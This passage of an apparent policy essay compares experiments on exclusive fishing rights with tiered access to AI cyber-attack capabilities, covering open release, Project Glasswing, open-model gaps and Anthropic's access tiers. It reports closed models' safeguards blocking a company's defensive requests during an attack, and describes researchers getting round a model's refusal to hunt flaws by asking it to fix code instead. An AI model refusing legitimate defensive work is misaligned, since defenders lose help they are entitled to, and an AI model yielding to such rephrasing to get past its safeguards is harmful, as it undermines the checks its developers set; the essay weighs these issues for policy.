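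Participants played in groups of five for ten rounds, each choosing to fish for one to eight hours per round. An additional hour always cost the group more than it earned the person fishing, so the group did best if everyone chose one hour, but each individual earned most by choosing eight. One set of groups received no advice. The others saw a recommended number of hours, which they were free to ignore, set by a vote (the median of the five proposals), by a randomly chosen leader, or by the researchers, who always recommended one hour.

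Players without advice fished for 4.3 hours on average. The average was not significantly different after a vote (4.1 hours) or with a leader (4.3). The outside recommendation reduced it to 3.6 hours (p < 0.01), but the reduction came almost entirely from Bunaken, the most ethnically and religiously mixed of the three sites, where the average fell from 4.8 hours to 3.0. After adjustment for player and village characteristics, the outside recommendation lowered fishing in Bunaken by about 1.7 hours, and voting lowered it by about 1.2. None of the three kinds of recommendation had a significant effect at the other two sites.

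Gallier and colleagues also compared how long players fished with the recommended level. Players who voted on a recommendation exceeded it by only 0.2 hours on average. Players given the researchers' recommendation exceeded it by 2.6 hours, even though they fished less in total than those who voted. The groups that voted complied more mainly because they had chosen a less strict recommendation, which averaged 3.9 hours.

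The same could happen if AI companies wrote their own code of conduct for a powerful model. They might follow it almost perfectly because it required little more than they were already doing. A developer should judge such a code by how much harm it prevents as well as by how often members break it. The differences between the three Indonesian sites also suggest that a rule-making process that works in one group of holders may do nothing in another.

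### When one fishery becomes two

Chile has many TURFs, and members of one can fish illegally in a neighbouring one. In *TURF Wars* (2019), Brozyna and Walsh tested what happens when exclusive groups are neighbours. The participants were 108 students at an American university, who took tokens from a shared account in a game that was not presented as fishing. Half played in united groups of six, each sharing one account. The others played in pairs of three-person groups. Each of these groups had its own account, and its members could also illegally take tokens from the neighbouring group's account.

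The researchers chose the numbers so that dividing the account should have made no difference. In both versions, the group would earn the most if each student took 10 tokens a period, while purely selfish players would take about 17. Each student played ten periods under outside management, with a legal limit of 12 tokens per person and a 10 percent chance of detection for anyone who exceeded it. In another ten, the group managed itself. Members chatted for two minutes, then voted on the limit and how much surveillance to pay for. Anyone caught lost a quarter of that period's profit.

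Students in the united groups took an average of 14.0 tokens. Those in the divided groups took 16.8, of which 11.3 came from their own account and 5.5 from their neighbours'. Members of divided groups were therefore more restrained with their own account than members of united groups, but what they took from their neighbours more than offset this restraint. Their incomes were 37 percent lower than those of the united groups.

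Groups did better under self-management than under an outside manager. Incomes were 23 percent higher, harvests were 12 percent lower, and the groups chose an average surveillance level of 18 percent, compared with the 10 percent the outside manager had provided. But self-management did not reduce poaching from the neighbours. In the regressions in *TURF Wars*, students whose own group had stricter surveillance took more from the other group, which suggests that stricter surveillance partly shifted the problem to the neighbours.

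These effects may be larger or smaller in other settings. The researchers deliberately set even the largest fine too low to deter a calculating player, to reproduce the weak enforcement found in many fisheries. Self-management gave students both the chance to talk and the power to vote, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. In the divided version, students could talk only to their own group, which made cooperation across the boundary harder.

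Displacement of this kind is a plausible risk when several AI developers run separate trusted-access programmes. A security firm might follow one developer's rules strictly because it values that access, and take its questionable work to a model whose owner checks less. The first developer would see only good behaviour, and couldn't tell whether the firm had become more careful overall without knowing what it did with the other model.

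### The people left outside

An exclusive right gives insiders a reason to conserve but does not reduce outsiders' desire to take the fish. In Chile, the resulting conflicts have included killings. Chávez, Murphy and Stranlund surveyed the 234 fishers who took part in their experiment and found that about 90 percent belonged to organisations that actively monitored their TURF. The fishers rated the effectiveness of their own union's monitoring at 5.9 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the government's at 4.1.

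The researchers divided participants into groups of six, with three insiders who had the right to harvest a stock of loco and three outsiders who could poach from it. Each loco was worth 200 pesos. Insiders could talk to one another and, in most versions, pay for monitoring, either by each deciding how much to pay or by voting on an equal payment for all three. They could not fine anyone, so the researchers acted as the government and imposed a fixed fine of either 650 or 1,300 pesos for every poached loco they detected.

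The incentive condition applies directly here. With a fine of 650 pesos, a one-in-three chance of detection makes the expected fine 217 pesos, just above the value of a loco. With a fine of 1,300 pesos, a one-in-six chance gives the same expected fine. The table shows the estimated changes compared with a version in which nobody monitored or fined poachers.

| Arrangement | Chance of detection needed | Locos poached, per outsider | Locos harvested, per insider | Earnings per insider, after monitoring costs |
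|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual payments, low fine | 33% | −11.4 | +10.5 | +1,348 pesos |
| Individual payments, high fine | 17% | −9.3 | +13.5 | +773 pesos (weak evidence) |
| Vote, low fine | 33% | −10.2 | +10.3 | +750 pesos (not significant) |
| Vote, high fine | 17% | −5.9 | +6.7 | +240 pesos (not significant) |

Enforcement reduced poaching in all four versions, and the insiders harvested more as a result. But they spent much of the gain on monitoring and were clearly better off only in the first version. When the fine was low, insiders also paid for too little monitoring to make poaching unprofitable.

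When the fine was high, the rights holders paid for more than enough enforcement to make poaching unprofitable, but outsiders kept poaching and lost money on average. Most of the loss fell on men, and women roughly broke even. Poaching generally changed little with the expected fine. Chávez and colleagues doubt that people would keep losing money like this outside an experiment. Even so, anyone who uses the incentive condition to set a penalty should allow for people who don't respond as it predicts, at least at first.

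*Managing and Defending the Commons* (2018), an earlier experiment by the same researchers, found that poaching makes insiders less restrained, much as open access does. The economic case for exclusive rights therefore depends on excluding outsiders. For a hosted AI model, that is mostly the provider's job, but stolen passwords and resold accounts weaken the right in much the same way as poaching. A holder that sees outsiders using the model freely has less to gain from protecting its own access.

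People may defend a right more fiercely if they feel they have earned it. De Geest, Kidwai and Portillo examined this in *Ours, Not Yours*, with 168 students in groups of four insiders and two outsiders. In some sessions, a computer chose the insiders at random. In others, the four students who did best at positioning sliders on a screen became the insiders. In half the sessions of each kind, insiders could pay to punish outsiders or one another.

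Earning the right did not make the insiders more careful with the resource. Without punishment, they put an average of 29.6 of their 50 points into harvesting when they had earned their position and 29.7 when they had received it by chance. With punishment, the averages were 26.5 and 28.1. Neither difference was significant. Both types of insider stayed fairly close to 25, the level that was best for the group.

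Insiders who had earned the right punished extreme poaching by outsiders more heavily. For the most extreme poaching, their expected punishment was almost twice as high as that from insiders who had not earned the right. But once insiders could punish, poaching was almost the same in both groups, at 33.2 points with earned rights and 34.3 without, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.84). Poaching had fallen from 42.1 points in the earned group (p = 0.05) and from 38.6 in the other (p = 0.42). Insiders of both types tended to ignore small amounts of poaching.

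Holders of AI capabilities can also guard a right without using it carefully. A company that worked hard to qualify for a programme might quickly report an impostor who uses its credentials, but be no more diligent than before about repairing the flaws it finds. Stewardship as defined earlier requires restraint in one's own use, and the students' behaviour provides no evidence that earning a right increases that restraint.

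It is unclear how far results from students apply to people whose living depends on a resource. Brozyna and Walsh cite the 2018 Chilean experiment as finding no significant difference between fishers and students. However, the two behaved quite differently in *The endogenous formation of common pool resource coalitions* (Chávez, Murphy and colleagues, 2023), which let players form their own coalitions to limit harvests. Fishers often paid for monitoring, which reduced poaching, and their coalition members generally earned more. Students formed fewer and smaller coalitions, seldom paid for monitoring even when it was profitable, and on average did no better than under open access. Experience in managing a shared resource may help exclusive groups work.

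### Exclusive rights in real fisheries

Data from commercial fisheries cover far more cases and much longer periods than these games. In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008) compiled records for 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. By 2003, 121 of them used catch shares, which give each fisher, community or cooperative a fixed fraction of a total catch that scientists set. The researchers counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10 percent of its previous maximum.

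By 2003 about 27 percent of the world's fisheries had collapsed by this definition, but the rate among those with catch shares was roughly half that of the rest. Before they adopted catch shares, these fisheries had been heading towards collapse much like the others. The simplest comparison put the benefit at 13.7 percentage points.

Governments did not choose the 121 fisheries at random, and many were in a few places such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia. To reduce this selection problem, the researchers matched them with other fisheries by ecosystem, genus or species. In models that also let the benefit grow over time, the estimated difference was about 7 percentage points with or without this matching. Each additional year with catch shares lowered the probability of collapse by about another 0.4 to 0.5 points, roughly cancelling the yearly rise of 0.54 points in other fisheries.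 The researchers calculated that if every fishery had switched to catch shares in 1970 with the same benefit, only 9 percent would have been in collapse by 2003.

Matching cannot remove every difference between fisheries, since a government that introduces catch shares may improve its science and policing at the same time. The measure of collapse is also indirect, because it uses catches rather than the number of fish in the sea, for which no global database existed. A fishery would count as collapsed if its managers cut the catch sharply to let the stock recover. The study left out territorial rights like Chile's because they usually cover much smaller areas than the catch data do.

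In a 2010 article, *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability*, Costello, Lynham and colleagues repeated the conclusion that catch shares prevent collapse but acknowledged that later studies had both supported and challenged it. Isaksen and Richter (2019) addressed the selection problem in *Tragedy, Property Rights, and the Commons*, using data on 800 species and 170 national fishing zones over more than 50 years. They compared changes in fisheries that adopted property rights with changes in those that did not. Separately, they used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the adoption of rights but should not otherwise affect the fish.

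Both methods indicated that property rights make collapse less likely. The benefit appeared greater where owners could transfer their rights, where the law protected ownership well, and where the species was valuable and reproduced quickly. Most of this fits the incentive condition, but the findings are less encouraging for AI programmes, whose members cannot sell their access and may lose it whenever the developer changes the terms.

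Research on whether owners themselves become better stewards is less consistent. Rivera-Hechem and colleagues cite several studies that together give mixed results, including *Using private rights to manage natural resources: Is stewardship linked to ownership?* (Gilmour, Day and Dwyer, 2012). They attribute the disagreement partly to the lack of evidence on what the same people would have done without the rights, and partly to reliance on fishers' accounts of their own compliance, since few people would report that theirs was poor. The studies also come from places with very different resources and laws.

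### Separating the limit from the right

Catch shares combine a limit on the total catch with an exclusive claim to part of it. Costello, Gaines and Lynham compared fisheries that have both with all other fisheries, some of which have a limit without shares and some of which have neither. The 7-point difference is therefore an estimate for the two policies together.

Suppose scientists set a limit of 100 tonnes for a fishery with ten boats. Without shares, the boats race until the total catch reaches 100 tonnes and the authorities close the season. If each boat instead has a 10-tonne share, it can catch its fish whenever it likes. If the authorities count every fish, the catch is 100 tonnes either way and the stock is equally safe. Shares save fishers the expense of racing, but they protect the fish only if they change something else, such as how honestly fishers report their catch or what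 limit they lobby for.

Exclusive rights could have a large effect on lobbying. If a proposal would cut this year's catch by 20 percent and make every later year's catch 5 percent larger, a boat owner whose permanent share is now 10 tonnes a year would give up 2 tonnes this year and gain half a tonne in each later year. If the owner values each year's fish at 90 percent of the previous year's, the future gain is worth 4.5 tonnes today, so the owner should support the cut. An owner with the same share who expects to lose access after two more seasons would gain only about 0.9 tonnes and should oppose it. Exclusive rights can therefore lead to better limits as well as better compliance with existing ones, but a study of collapse rates cannot separate these effects from the effect of simply having a limit.

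In the loco and hake game, every player had the same quota of 100 units, so a stricter rule cannot explain the 28-point gap in the high-performing associations. Despite its weaknesses, the game is therefore more informative about stewardship than the much larger study of catch shares.

The AI equivalents of the catch limit are the developer's filters, caps on the volume of requests and rules on permitted purposes. A developer could apply all of these to a public service that anyone may join, and any harm they prevented there would be an effect of the controls. If a restricted programme with the same limits led to less harm than the public service, exclusivity could explain only the part of the difference that remained after accounting for who was admitted.

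## Choosing between open release and tiered access

Filters, usage caps and rules on permitted purposes work only while the developer hosts the model, so the developer first has to decide whether to restrict the capability at all. It can ask four questions, in this order:

1. What does the capability add to what attackers can already do? If criminals can download a model that does the same job, restricting a new one protects almost nobody.
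2. Who gains from wide use? Thousands of organisations could use a tool that repairs their code, but very few have a legitimate use for one that writes malware for power stations.
3. Can the developer reverse the release? It can close a hosted service within hours, but it can never recall published weights.
4. How long would restriction keep others from getting an equivalent? Six months may be long enough to repair the most dangerous flaws, while two weeks probably isn't.

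If the capability adds nothing, the developer can release it. If it adds a lot, the developer has to weigh the benefits of wide use against harm that may be permanent. A restriction is then worthwhile only if it stays effective long enough for defenders to do something useful.

People have argued over these questions since at least 2019, when OpenAI held back the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The company published larger versions in stages and released the full model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The researcher Toby Shevlane later coined the term "structured access" for the alternative of offering a model only through an interface the developer controls.

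By 2024 the debate had turned to marginal risk, the extra harm that a release makes possible compared with existing tools. That year Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics should compare what people can do with open models with what they could already do with tools such as search engines, and found the existing research insufficient to measure the difference. According to Toh and Jain, the NTIA, an American government agency, also concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them. That conclusion is weak evidence about a new release, because the models of 2024 could do much less than today's, but the method of assessing marginal risk still applies.

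### Three approaches to differential access

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) uses "differential access" to mean shaping who gets advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The term comes from a May 2025 report that Ee and Kraprayoon co-wrote, which describes three approaches.

| Approach | Suitable capabilities | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
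| Promote access | Lower-risk ones, or ones that open models already match | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Little oversight of how people use them |
| Manage access | Medium-risk ones, and some higher-risk ones | Vetted defenders, usually in tiers | Costly to run, and may favour large organisations |
| Deny by default | The highest-risk ones, such as those that would give a criminal gang a state's abilities | A few selected defenders | Most defenders are unprepared if attackers get the capability anyway |

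Even the strictest approach gives some defenders access. In one version, the model's operator lets almost nobody use it directly but runs simulated attacks for organisations that want to test their defences. A hospital could then learn where it is vulnerable without using the model itself.

The selection procedure has six steps. The example here is a hypothetical model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in).

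1. **Assess the capability.** The 2025 report borrows a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute that runs from 0 (no skill) through 3 (an experienced practitioner) and 4 (an expert) to 6 (a well-resourced state). Suppose the model scores 5 for finding and exploiting flaws and 3 for avoiding detection. The highest score counts, so the developer treats it as a 5. It also considers what others could build by adding tools or further training.
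2. **Set a goal.** The developer decides to reduce serious flaws in the open-source code on which hospitals and banks depend.
3. **Assess the defenders.** It rates them by how securely they could use the model and how much depends on them. A maker of operating systems scores highly on both. A hospital is critical but may not have the staff to use the model, while an independent researcher may have the skill but protect few systems directly.
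4. **Choose an approach.** A score of 5 rules out publishing the weights. If tests show that safeguards reliably stop the model from planning whole attacks, the developer can manage access. Major software suppliers get the full model, and vetted researchers get a version that can prove a flaw is real but won't plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary safeguards. If the safeguards fail the tests, the developer denies access by default.
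5. **Plan how defenders will use it.** Hospitals receive the benefit through security companies that already serve them, and volunteers who maintain open-source code receive money and staff to handle the extra reports.
6. **Add the technical controls.** These include identity checks and monitoring.

The developer then repeats the assessment as defenders repair their software and rival models improve.

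The procedure's main weakness is that it uses capability as a proxy for risk. A level 5 model adds a lot of risk if the best tool available to attackers is at level 3, but very little if they already have another at level 5. The 2025 report partly allows for this by suggesting that developers widen access once open models have caught up. A developer could measure the gap by running the same tests on the best open model, with the same tools and compute.

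### The case for open release

A developer can vet thousands of defenders, but millions of organisations run vulnerable software. Many of them depend on small security firms, volunteers and independent researchers whom a selective programme would probably miss. With open weights, a company can also run a model on its own machines to examine confidential code, and people can adapt the model to languages and industries that the large developers neglect.

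Safeguards can block defenders from getting help during an attack. When attackers struck Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face then defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, an article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

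Better safeguards may not solve this problem, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it require much of the same knowledge. Katie Moussouris, a security executive, reviewed a study in which Anthropic's model Fable 5 refused when researchers asked it to look for security problems in some code. The researchers then asked the models to fix the code, and used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris concluded, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, that a developer can't remove this capability without making the models worse at fixing bugs.

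That study led the American government to impose export controls on the models in June 2026, and Anthropic disabled the models for everyone within days of releasing them. In a public letter, 42 security leaders called the controls a unilateral disarmament of Western defenders. The episode shows how much power restricted access gives to a few companies and the governments that regulate them. A hospital that builds its defences around a hosted model can lose them overnight because of a decision it had no part in, whereas nobody can take away weights it has downloaded.

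Open release also allows outside scrutiny, because researchers who have the weights can repeat a developer's tests and look for problems it missed or chose not to report. Ee and Kraprayoon support managed access but concede that it makes a developer's claims harder to verify.

Finally, criminals ignore terms of use. A ransomware gang can use a stolen account or an open model without applying for access, while an honest researcher has to wait for approval. Restrictions may therefore slow defenders more than attackers.

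### The case for restriction

The argument about criminals applies even more strongly to open models, because licence terms are the only rules left on their use. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose open models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. A hosted model can refuse a request whether or not the user has read the terms, and the developer can close the account afterwards.

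A developer can also later release a model it restricted unnecessarily, having delayed some benefits, but it cannot recall the weights of a dangerous model once it has published them. A developer that is unsure whether its model is dangerous therefore has reason to start with restricted access, provided that it later reviews the decision.

Safeguards on published weights are also easy to remove deliberately, and Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident when they train a model further. Standard tests may miss the change. Toh and Jain conclude that a safety evaluation covers only the model the developer tested. It provides little information about the altered copies that people make and pass on.

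Nobody keeps a general record of what people do with open weights. A hosting company may log requests to its own copy, but someone running the model privately creates no such log. The absence of a known catastrophe is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a hosted one. Without a general record, nobody can measure whether people using open models are more or less careful than vetted users.

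Supporters of openness can answer that none of this matters if attackers already have an equivalent. Releasing a capability that is already public gives up very little control, even though the developer can't undo the release. They can also argue that restricting a hosted model may send customers to a model with no controls. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, from July 2026, argues that the American government's unpredictable decisions about access were encouraging people to adopt Chinese open models. Those models' lower price also attracted customers, so it is hard to tell how much the restrictions contributed.

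The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Most supporters of restriction, including Toh and Jain, want less capable models to stay open. Özcan and colleagues propose deciding each release by how safe the model has been shown to be. The two sides disagree mostly about the size of the marginal risk from the most capable models and about who should have to prove it.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in April 2026

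The best-known disagreement about access in 2026 was between two forms of restriction. Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview and warned that the model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release widely. A week later, OpenAI said it would expand its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, with stricter identity checks for stronger capabilities. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, objected to "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

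OpenAI's approach reaches more defenders but relies more on identity checks and monitoring, because a company can't get to know thousands of users as well as it knows 40. Anthropic's approach makes each holder easier to supervise, but it leaves the choice of who is protected first to one company. Ee and Kraprayoon criticise both for lacking a concrete plan to help the organisations that most need it. Hospitals and water utilities often can't use a powerful model even if they have access to it.

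The security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that there was much to restrict. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called it "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and complained that Anthropic expected the public to trust it without seeing the details. The 42 security leaders also said that other systems had comparable abilities, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7.

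If Schneier is right, the restriction had little security benefit and access to Mythos was worth little to its holders, so fear of losing it would not have made them much more careful. But Schneier's short post does not compare the models, and Anthropic's claim is hard to confirm or refute without the missing data. Two models might also find the same flaws while only one can turn them into working attacks.

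A fair test would give different models the same code and the same tools. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini did this with eight models at the security company Hacktron. The models searched a web application for 15 flaws that its maintainers had fixed after the models' training data ended, and they had no internet access, so they could not look up the answers. Open models found somewhat fewer flaws than the best closed ones, and the researchers described the gap as narrow. But the application was small, and the gap might be wider for a browser or an operating system.

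OpenAI later moved closer to Anthropic's position. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest capabilities in that area. Anthropic had meanwhile begun to offer its successor model more widely. A company's position in this debate seems to depend partly on how capable its newest model is.

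### How far behind open models are

Restricting a closed model loses most of its effect once an open model catches up. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measured how long catching up takes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). For each major open model, Raschka noted the day its weights became public and looked for the earliest generally available closed model that had scored at least as well on a fixed set of tests.

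Most of the delays were between two and six months. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of the analysis, gives delays of 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model in early December.

These figures show the gap at its narrowest, on the day an open model comes out. The gap then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By 3 December, 93 days had passed since Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi by 368 points to 337. Raschka's method also leaves out closed models available only to vetted users, so a restricted model's lead may be longer.

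Other estimates range more widely. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the software organisation Mozilla put the gap at about 4.4 months in September, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but the research group Epoch AI had reached a similar figure. Ee and Kraprayoon give about eight months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

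Someone who has the weights may still be unable to run them. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scores noticeably lower. The hardware requirement is an obstacle for an amateur, but an organised gang can rent the computers or pay a company that hosts the model.

A developer that wants to publish weights could also leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data. This should be harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, because a user has to supply the missing material instead of switching off a refusal. But anyone with the weights can try to supply it, and some hacking ability probably comes from general skill with code, which a developer can't remove without making the product much less useful.

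On these estimates, a developer should expect a restriction to last months rather than years. Exclusive access this brief gives holders little reason to be careful unless they expect the programme to get each new model first. A developer that wants careful holders therefore has to give them good reason to expect this.

### What a head start is worth

Ee and Kraprayoon call the months before a dangerous capability becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer", when society can prepare. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to get ready for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). How much those months help depends on how quickly defenders repair their software.

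Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws. If the developer releases it openly, attackers can find all of them immediately, but the many new defenders repair a share *s* of the remaining flaws each month. If the developer restricts it, a small group of holders repairs a share *r* each month for *T* months, until an equivalent open model appears. During those months, attackers can still find a share *q* of the flaws with their existing tools. After that, attackers can find all the remaining flaws, and defenders repair a share *s* of them each month.

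Exposure can be measured in flaw-months, where one flaw-month is a flaw that attackers can find and that stays unrepaired for a month. Open release produces 1,000/*s* flaw-months in total. Restriction produces

1,000 × [*q*(1 − (1 − *r*)ᵀ)/*r* + (1 − *r*)ᵀ/*s*].

The table assumes that open release would get 20 percent of the remaining flaws repaired each month. Exposure is rounded to the nearest hundred.

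| Months of exclusivity | Holders' monthly repair rate | Flaws left at the end | Flaw-months if attackers can already find 10% | Flaw-months if attackers can already find 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (open release) | – | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 5% | 815 | 4,400 | 5,900 |
| 8 | 5% | 663 | 4,000 | 6,700 |
| 4 | 20% | 410 | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 8 | 20% | 168 | 1,300 | 2,900 |

Restriction reduces exposure exactly when *q* is less than *r*/*s*. If holders repair 5 percent of the flaws a month and the public would repair 20 percent, restriction helps only while attackers can find less than a quarter of the flaws without the new model. A longer head start does not change this threshold, but it increases the effect of restriction, whether good or bad. The extra four months therefore increase exposure when holders are slow and attackers are already capable.

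This is a good reason to ask about marginal risk first. It also makes the doubt about Mythos's abilities no more important than Schneier's other complaint, that hardly any of the flaws found through Project Glasswing had been patched by June. If exclusive access made holders more diligent, *r* would rise. But a developer can raise *r* even if access has no effect on diligence, by choosing holders who can repair software used by millions. A few large suppliers might repair flaws faster than the public would, since a flood of reports from strangers can overwhelm the volunteers who maintain open-source code. In that case *r* is greater than *s*, and restriction reduces exposure regardless of what attackers already have.

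The calculation treats all flaws as equally dangerous and leaves out any benefit from delay itself. Delay helps if defenders use it to improve attack detection or, for a biological capability, to prepare vaccines. The repair rate should also count only fixes that users have installed, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which the open model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox's published security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update.

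### The dispute over cryptographic findings

In late 2026 AI companies had to make the same choice about research results. Their unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. Nobody can recall a published method once others have read it, just as nobody can recall published weights.

The companies varied how much they published according to the danger. In July, Anthropic openly described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). On 30 November, after showing drafts to outside cryptographers and the American government, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, a basis for several new standards designed to withstand quantum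 computers. The new attack in these papers was far slower than existing methods at the key sizes people use. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Zvi quotes Elliot Glazer's complaint that weeks of secrecy about a harmless result had caused needless panic.

Other findings were more serious. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

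The dispute was over whether the research itself should slow down; hardly anyone objected to withholding a method that could break systems in use. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to suspend the research, although they appeared to be continuing. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reported that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. On this view, even a well-guarded discovery adds to what an adversary might take.

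The day before the joint statement, which cites her, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing discovery. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports responsible disclosure and closer work with security agencies, but says that caution about publishing is different from slowing discovery. She argues that people gain confidence in cryptographic systems when those systems survive attack, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

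Her second point concerns how long a restriction would last. A pause deprives defenders of their warning and gains them little if rivals are only a few months behind, but it looks better if rivals are many years behind and likely to steal the results. The open-model gap suggests that rivals are months behind, but it measures general ability, and the companies used unreleased models and possibly a great deal of computing. The companies have also withheld their discovery timelines, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how far behind rivals are.

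Repair time also matters, because replacing the cryptography in a large organisation takes far longer than installing an ordinary software patch. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to spend several years replacing their own and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Publishing a working attack early would therefore expose many systems for a long time, while researchers who continued the work privately could tell defenders which systems to replace first.

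Goldwasser's other point, about open scrutiny, is harder to reconcile with what the companies did, because outside cryptographers can't check findings they haven't seen. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, made up of more than 20 cryptographers, had suggested a partial remedy in its response to the lattice papers. It asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. A company could publish this, at least for the systems that resisted attack, without revealing a working attack.

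## Setting the tiers and the conditions of access

A developer that restricts a capability must decide who gets how much access, what they must do to keep it, and what happens when they break a rule. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their rules several times in 2026. In each company's security programme, a person or organisation that proves its identity and accepts certain precautions now gets fewer refusals from the company's models.

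### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026 Anthropic replaced the single level of access in its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. All three include the same models, among them Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's most capable model for security work. The tiers differ in how far Anthropic relaxes the safeguards.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
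| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking flaws | Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit, but an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
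| Security controls | Multi-factor login; API keys (the codes software uses to log in) replaced at least weekly | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

No tier permits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage or the mass destruction of data.

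An organisation submits one application through an account owner or administrator, giving its legal name, address and registration number. An individual shows a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. All applicants describe their security work. Red Team applicants must also supply evidence of their expertise, such as staff certifications, an industry accreditation or a report on an earlier test. Anthropic reviews Specialized applicants together with the American government. Those who qualify only for a lower tier can use that tier while the review continues.

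After approval, an administrator usually must turn on access for a specific role or workspace (a section of the account with its own members). In the two higher tiers, the administrator may add only people on the team named in the application.

The approval covers security work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A testing firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval for each service. It can apply to run a "managed service", in which its own staff use Claude and the client receives only finished work that those staff have reviewed. A firm with Defense Access can also apply to sell a tool whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. It had explained in August that the danger is greatest when a malicious user can steer a model directly,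 and much lower when the user receives only a patch or an alert.

Anthropic can withdraw access for policy violations at its sole discretion. Applicants it rejects can keep using the ordinary models and reapply after seven days.

### How Project Glasswing became a tier

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, counting both the large companies named at the launch and about 40 other organisations. Anthropic then extended it to about 150 more in over fifteen countries. By early June it had about 200 partners, including the American government, according to teiss' *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*.

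At the time of that expansion, Anthropic did not think it could open the model to everyone. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse. It planned to admit more infrastructure providers and open-source maintainers, and to give many more organisations access for specific defensive tasks through the Cyber Verification Program.

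The October reform joined the two schemes. Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without having to seek approval again for current models. An independent bug hunter with a paid plan and a passport could apply for Defense Access and, if approved, use a Mythos model under tighter safeguards. An individual might now get access in two days to a class of model that had been limited to a short list of partners six months earlier.

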